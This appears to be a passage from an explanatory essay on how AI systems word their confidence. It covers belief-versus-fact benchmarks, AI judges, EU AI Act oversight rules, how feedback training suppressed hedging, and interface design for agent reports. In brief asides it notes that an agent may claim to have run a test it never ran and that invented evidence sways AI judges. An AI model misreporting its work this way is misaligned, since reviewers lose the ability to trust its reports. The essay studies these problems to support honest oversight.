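A model that passes on a report also has to interpret the report's verbs. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this with KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions. In some of the questions, a user states a claim and the model is asked whether it is true. Models confirmed true claims 92.1% of the time when the user began with "I know", 85.7% when the user used no such phrase and 83.7% when the user began with "I believe".

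So presenting a claim as knowledge made models more likely to agree with it, as it does with people. But a higher rate of agreement with true claims could mean either that the phrase helped models recognise the truth or that it made them more likely to agree whether or not a claim was true. As with the human reviewer, distinguishing between these explanations also requires the rate of agreement with false claims.

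Other questions test whether a model can report a belief without judging it. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user says they believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The right answer is 10%, but the model may instead explain that this is a myth. When users stated false beliefs in the first person, models in the 2024 paper acknowledged them only 54.4% of the time.

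The published study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user wrote "I believe". When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes", they were only 1.6% less likely to do so. Zou said that models designed for reasoning were also inconsistent.

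This matters when a supervisor asks a model what an agent believed when it made a mistake. If the agent wrote "I believe the backup is complete" and it was not, the supervisor needs to learn both that the agent believed this and that it was false. The results suggest that a model will report the belief more reliably if the log contains "the agent believes" rather than the agent's own "I believe", but the researchers tested statements about users and people such as Mary, not agents' logs.

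Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated the first-person test with ten models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. A typical question had the form "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", to which the answer is always yes. The table shows how much more often the models answered correctly when X was true than when it was false:

| Expression | Difference, in percentage points |
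|---|---|
| I vaguely remember | +50 |
| I am certain | +49 |
| I believe | +28 |
| I seriously doubt | −14 |

The list includes "think" but not "know", for which the nearest equivalent is "I am certain". Models were much worse at acknowledging a false belief introduced with "I am certain" than one introduced with "I believe". The pattern was similar when confidence was stated as a percentage. The five largest models answered well for anything from "0% confident" to "80% confident", but at "100% confident" their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points.

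Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to the model checking whether X is true when the question is whether the user believes it. About 43% of the written reasoning they examined was mainly fact-checking. On false claims, answers that followed such reasoning were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Other features of the question could have caused both the fact-checking and the errors, so they also changed the instructions. For four expressions of belief, including "believe" and "think", telling models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%.

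The models could therefore do the task when the instruction was clear. A supervisor could ask separately what the agent believed and whether that belief was true. Fact-checking helps with the second question, but a model can do it from memory only if the claim is general knowledge. It has to check the server to find out whether a folder is in use.

### AI judges

An organisation with more reports than its reviewers can read may first screen them with an AI judge, a language model that grades other systems' output. A report's wording could then affect whether a person sees it.

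*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers to factual questions. The researchers added expressions of certainty or doubt to the answers without changing whether they were right, and each judge had a reference answer to compare with. The table shows how often two of the judges accepted answers written by GPT-4. The last two columns give sensitivity and criterion, calculated from these rates.

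| Judge and wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no marker | 95.0% | 53.2% | 1.6 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, doubt | 47.8% | 12.8% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, no marker | 94.8% | 32.1% | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, doubt | 91.8% | 23.8% | 2.1 | −0.3 |

Expressions of doubt mostly made the smaller judge stricter, so it rejected far more answers, both right and wrong. It also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The larger judge became slightly stricter but could tell them apart as well as before. Expressions of certainty had smaller effects, and they also made most judges a little less accepting than plain wording did. Human judges' verdicts depended on whether the answer was right, not on whether it expressed doubt or certainty.

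Newer AI judges resist confident wording fairly well. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of answers in which the wrong one sounded assertive ("It is definitively established that") and the right one sounded hesitant ("It is possible that"). Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. When the researchers had the two weaker judges review their own verdicts for bias, both rose to 96.2%. Some of the errors may have been unrelated to wording, since the models would probably have made a few on neutrally worded pairs too.

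Made-up evidence misled the same judges much more than an assertive tone did. When the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 51.0%, about the rate expected from guessing. Adding a warning about this bias to the instructions raised Gemma 4's score to 74.8%. If the judge can't open the access log, an agent that writes "I know, because the access log shows no activity since March" may therefore be riskier than one that writes only "I know".

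Model judges may mark hedged answers down more when they have no right answer to compare them with. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven models score answers to job interview questions on a five-point scale. Each answer had two versions with the same content, but only one used phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". The hedged versions scored 2.61 on average and the others 3.28. The researchers chose hedges meant to sound like a way of speaking, not a gap in knowledge. These models were older than the ones Yin and colleagues tested, so today's models may penalise hedges less. But an organisation that uses a model to score reports for general quality should check that the model doesn't mark down honest doubt.

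### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose. Article 14 contains rules about human reviewers for high-risk systems, which include certain uses in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and AI in products such as those already covered by EU safety law. An agent that clears disk space would probably not count as high-risk.

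According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that provides such a system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, for instance with a stop button.

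For some systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

The article does not prescribe or forbid particular verbs, but the duty to enable correct interpretation could still apply to them. If a screen displays "the system knows this is the suspect" when the system has only calculated a 70% match, a reviewer could easily misinterpret the output. It is unclear whether a court would apply the duty this way.

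These rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates, partly because the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management.

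Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough, because automation bias can come from the reviewer's motivation and organisation as well as from the system's design. The Act requires only the provider to enable awareness, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. That organisation has a separate duty to choose reviewers with the necessary skills. Breaches would also be hard to prove, because showing that a reviewer relied too much on an output often requires knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias.

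Awareness of automation bias has limits, as the example of 100 reports shows. Suppose a reviewer who approves 80% of reports learns about the bias and goes back to approving 50%. Wrong approvals fall from 16 to 10, but the reviewer has to make 30 more checks. If the employer allows time for only 20, the reviewer can't act on the warning. Awareness also doesn't show which reports are wrong. To identify those, the reviewer needs better evidence, or wording that varies with how likely a report is to be wrong.

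### Who made the decision

The phrase "the AI's judgement" can make it harder to see that a person or organisation chose to act on an output. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between producing an output and deciding to use it. People choose the data, thresholds and settings in which a system operates. The article recommends that laws use verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "score" for what systems do, and keep "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or practical consequences.

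The argument is mainly about clear rules and doesn't depend on how readers react to a word. It has less support as a claim about readers, since human-like wording did not shift blame onto the AI in Hou and colleagues' experiment. But the participants gave general opinions, whereas an investigator has to work out from a particular report who approved what.

The wording of an incident report can leave out the most useful fact. "The agent knew the folder was unused and deleted it" leaves the investigator with nobody to question, and is also false if the folder was in use. "The agent classified the folder as unused, and the team had set it to delete such folders without approval" identifies a setting that the team chose and can change.

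## Why AI systems use the verbs they do, and how the wording can be set

When an agent writes "I know the folder is unused" in its log, the choice of "know" comes largely from how developers trained its language model. They first train a base model to continue text, which exposes it to the ways people use "know" and "think". They then train it on example conversations. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. The developers then train the language model to generate answers that the reward model scores highly.

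### How human feedback discouraged doubt

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of this process. When asked to indicate how sure they were, base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often. Without such a request, only 5% of the answers from the nine models in the main study contained any expression of certainty or doubt.

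To look for the cause, the researchers tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Developers usually train reward models so that when one answer scores *d* points higher than another, the predicted odds that people will prefer it are e^*d* to 1. The 5.89-point gap between plain statements and doubt would mean odds of about 360 to 1 in favor of the plain statement.

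The people whose choices trained this reward model were much less one-sided. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so people did not favor "I'm certain" either. The reward model's scores may be so one-sided because the openings it scored had no city after them, unlike the answers it was trained on. The scores are better evidence that training discouraged doubt than of how strongly it did so.

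People may also have had a good reason to reject hedged answers, because in Zhou and colleagues' exam, answers that expressed doubt were wrong more often. A reward model that learns from such choices could penalise hedging as well as mistakes. Telling raters not to mind hedges wouldn't solve this, but developers could show them pairs of answers that make the same claim, such as naming the same city, and differ only in wording, along with how likely the claim is to be right.

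Besides feedback, example conversations and the role a model is given may influence its wording. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* examined four public collections of example conversations and found more expressions of certainty than of doubt in three of them, although many expressions could be read either way. It also put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words or numbers but not both, or didn't express it at all. When they played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed it. A company that instructs its assistant to be deferential might therefore make it say "I think" more often without changing how often it is right.

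### Measuring whether a verb fits

A verb is faithful if it conveys as much confidence as the model has. To measure this, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, ask a model the same question 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original. If 8 of the 20 name a different city, the model's confidence in Nouakchott is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. Another language model then estimates how likely the claim would seem to someone who had only the answer's wording to go on. Yona and colleagues call this its decisiveness. For an answer with one claim,

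faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

If "It's Nouakchott" has a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is 0.6, and if "I think it's Nouakchott" has a decisiveness of 0.7, its faithfulness is 0.9. Unnecessary doubt also lowers the score, so "I think" would score only 0.7 if all 20 answers agreed.

Yona and colleagues compared models by their average faithfulness, giving every level of confidence equal weight. On this measure, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The Gemini and GPT models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when asked ordinary questions, because they expressed no doubt. Instructions to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged when they were confident and sounded certain when they weren't.

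These averages can mislead, because a model that conveyed 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.75, higher than any model in the study, yet readers couldn't tell from its wording which answers to check. Developers therefore also have to test whether a model's wording is more confident for right answers than for wrong ones.

Faithfulness to the model doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, either. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia all 20 times, "I'm sure it's Sydney" is faithful. The measure can show that a verb misrepresents the model, but someone deciding whether to act needs to know how often such answers are right.

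### How newer models word their answers

Chatbots still seldom expressed doubt by default in 2025. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes a Columbia Journalism Review test from that March in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from short extracts. It was wrong 67% of the time, but hedged only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. They asked each question once without mentioning uncertainty, once with an instruction to hedge when unsure, and once with a request for a numerical confidence score. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give 50%.

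| Model | Ordinary question | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 70% | 53% |

The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 most. It also reduced the average gap between the confidence that model's wording conveyed and its accuracy from 54 percentage points to 20, while GPT-5's gap stayed at 47. GPT-5's numbers were much more informative than its words, but Claude Sonnet 4's numbers were no better than guessing, so a developer can't assume that one format suits every model. Letting GPT-5 reason at length before answering also improved its wording.

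Refusals may explain part of these results. "I don't know" counts as zero confidence in the table's percentages, so a model can score well by declining questions it would get wrong, even if it chooses poorly between "I think" and "I'm sure".

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that in 2026 models still had trouble matching their phrases to their confidence.

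To convert words into numbers, Tao and colleagues collected people's ratings of phrases and trained a small model to predict them. Its typical error was about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, half that of GPT-5 on the same task. However, the researchers tested it on only 1,622 of the original 10,000 phrases, because they dropped those with fewer than three ratings in the usual range. The error is probably larger for phrases that people disagree about. Tao and colleagues accept that both 30% and 70% are reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", so an AI system can't use "I believe" in a way that conveys its confidence accurately to readers at both ends of that range.

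Training can also make a model hedge without a special instruction. Tao and colleagues estimated the confidence of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on each of 200 SimpleQA questions by measuring how much its repeated answers differed. They then trained it on 8,000 answers worded to match those estimates. On a different set of questions, taken from web searches, a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one 73% of the time, up from 50% before training. On the remaining SimpleQA questions, the figure rose only from 48% to 58%.

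*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes another method, LACIE, in which a second model plays the listener and decides whether to accept each of the first model's answers. Developers use these decisions, and whether the answers were right, to teach the first model which wording to prefer. This method comes closer to the purpose of a verb in an answer, which is to help someone decide whether to act. Because the listener is a language model, developers would have to check that people respond to the phrases in the same way.

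### What readers gain when the wording matches

Language models often have information about their own reliability that their answers leave out. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this with 301 participants and three models. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability of "true".

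These probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. When people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, their estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", whatever the model's confidence. The researchers then simulated a system with matched wording by keeping only the responses in which the phrase fit the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the model gave its answer a low probability. For these responses, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy than in the first experiment, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gaps between people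 and models on both measures narrowed for all three models, but people's estimates generally remained less well calibrated than the models' own probabilities.

The simulation may understate the benefit, since its participants saw phrases that were often mismatched and had no reason to learn to trust them.

Matched wording didn't help people choose more correct answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, they selected the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. They had realised that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. "I think" is more useful to someone who can look the answer up, ask a colleague or decide not to act.

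### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first version included "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* says the 2025 revision kept that instruction as a guideline. Users and developers can override guidelines, as OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains, so a company that builds a product on an OpenAI model could ask it for firmer wording.

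In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Although this passage names no verbs, it implies that "I know" would be wrong for a claim Claude has 60% confidence in, and that "I think" could be wrong for one it has 99% confidence in.

Under the constitution, Claude should also not create false impressions through "misleading implicature", which means suggesting something without saying it. Readers tend to infer from "I think" that the speaker lacks firm evidence, so using the phrase only out of politeness could mislead them. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers as dishonest when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people, so Claude can't meet the standard by hedging everything.

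Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 (*Claude's new constitution*), but publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published guidelines, with other language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average score, 84%, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. These scores cover many kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how well either model expressed uncertainty.

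### Five ways to word the same claim

Suppose the agent that clears disk space has 80% confidence that a folder is unused. Its designer could present the claim in several ways:

- **No verb:** "The folder is unused."
- **A number:** "The folder is unused (80%)."
- **A verb with a fixed range:** "I think the folder is unused", where the product defines "I think" as 60–85%.
- **The evidence:** "I searched two of the three servers and found no program that uses the folder."
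- **An indicator outside the text:** "The folder is unused", with a label below that reads "Medium confidence".

The plain statement is the shortest, but people treat it as confident, so they miss the 20% chance of error. Zhou and colleagues advise keeping it for confident answers, which makes sense only if the system expresses doubt the rest of the time. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a plain statement means the system is almost certain or is just its default wording.

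A number can be compared directly with the action threshold, so a reviewer who should act at 75% can approve the deletion if the 80% is accurate. But people disagree about what such a number means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* adds that a number can seem better founded than it is. A short explanation, such as "right in about 80 of 100 similar cases", would prevent some of this confusion, provided someone has counted the cases.

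Giving each word a fixed probability range addresses its vagueness. According to research cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The paper notes that fields such as intelligence analysis have standard definitions for these words, and cites guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence. An AI product could do the same, but users would have to learn the definitions or see them on the screen. A range can also be too wide to settle a decision. If "I think" covers 60–85% and the threshold for acting is 75%, the reviewer can't tell from the verb whether to act.

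"Know" is a poor fit for any such scale because it presupposes that the claim is true. If a system said "I know" whenever it was 99% confident, and that confidence was accurate, one in 100 of the claims it said it knew would be false. "Almost certain" would express the same confidence without that presupposition.

Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing phrases by testing them. Before releasing a product, a developer could measure how often its intended users rely on answers containing each phrase, then set the model's wording accordingly. A medical product could require higher model confidence than a quiz game before using phrases after which people seldom check the answer.

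Stating the evidence helps a reviewer decide what to check. A reviewer who reads "I searched two of the three servers" knows that one server still needs checking, which they couldn't tell from "I know" or "80%". A programmer can learn more from "I ran the test and it passed" than from "I know the code works", because they can read the test and see what it covers.

The research on this option is indirect. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medication. Answers that combined source icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree" scored 3.50 out of 5 for giving enough information to judge their accuracy, while answers with a confidence rating in a separate speech bubble scored 3.34. Participants only rated the answers, so the experiment can't show whether sources make people act more wisely. It also didn't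 compare "I ran the test" with "I know".

Evidence can also persuade people without informing them. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was right. A model can generate "I ran the test" when it hasn't run anything. Software that records the agent's commands could add that statement instead, with a link to the result, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

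Designers can change a confidence indicator outside the text without retraining the model. The indicator can also use information the model doesn't have, such as how often the system has been right before. But the indicators that Warren and colleagues tested had small effects. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those marked as low confidence. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the kind of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust fell most when an answer marked as high confidence turned out to be wrong.

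Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but in the experiment, initial trust ratings were lowest for answers with percentages and highest for answers with labels. The experiment used 85% for high confidence, and "high" may sound surer than 85%, so the lower ratings aren't necessarily a fault of percentages. A designer who picks the format people trust most could therefore pick the one that hides the most doubt.

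Warren and colleagues also cite research in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. A label or highlight can therefore have the same drawback as a hedge in the text.

These options can work together. For the folder, the agent could write "I think the folder is unused. I searched two of the three servers", and the screen could link to the search results. A hurried reviewer can see from "I think" that they should be careful, and a reviewer with more time can use the evidence to decide what to check.

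### Whether hedging wastes good answers

A system that hedges more will lead people to reject or ignore some correct answers. Experiments have found this with both first-person hedges and hedged explanations. If a system is usually right, more hedging could do more harm than good, and people who see "I think" on every answer may stop paying attention to it.

How much extra checking hedging causes depends on which answers the system hedges. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. Its internal confidence is low for 200 answers, of which 60% are right, and high for the other 800, of which 97.5% are right. Suppose also that the reader checks every hedged answer. If the system hedges everything, the reader makes 1,000 checks to find 100 mistakes. If it hedges only the 200 low-confidence answers, the reader finds 80 mistakes in 200 checks, or one for every 2.5 checks instead of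 one for every 10.

Some readers can't check an answer and will ignore it if it is hedged. Hedging the 200 answers makes these readers lose 120 right ones and avoid 80 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, which is probably true for deleting files but not for solving a crossword.

The reply fails if the system can't identify its doubtful answers. If it hedged 200 answers at random, a reader who checked them all would find only 20 mistakes, no more than by checking any other 200. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-5 to hedge, its hedging was close to random, while Claude Sonnet 4's was much more informative. The instruction "hedge when you are unsure" could therefore work well for one model but waste readers' time with another. Developers should measure how well a model's hedges separate right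 answers from wrong ones before telling it to hedge more.
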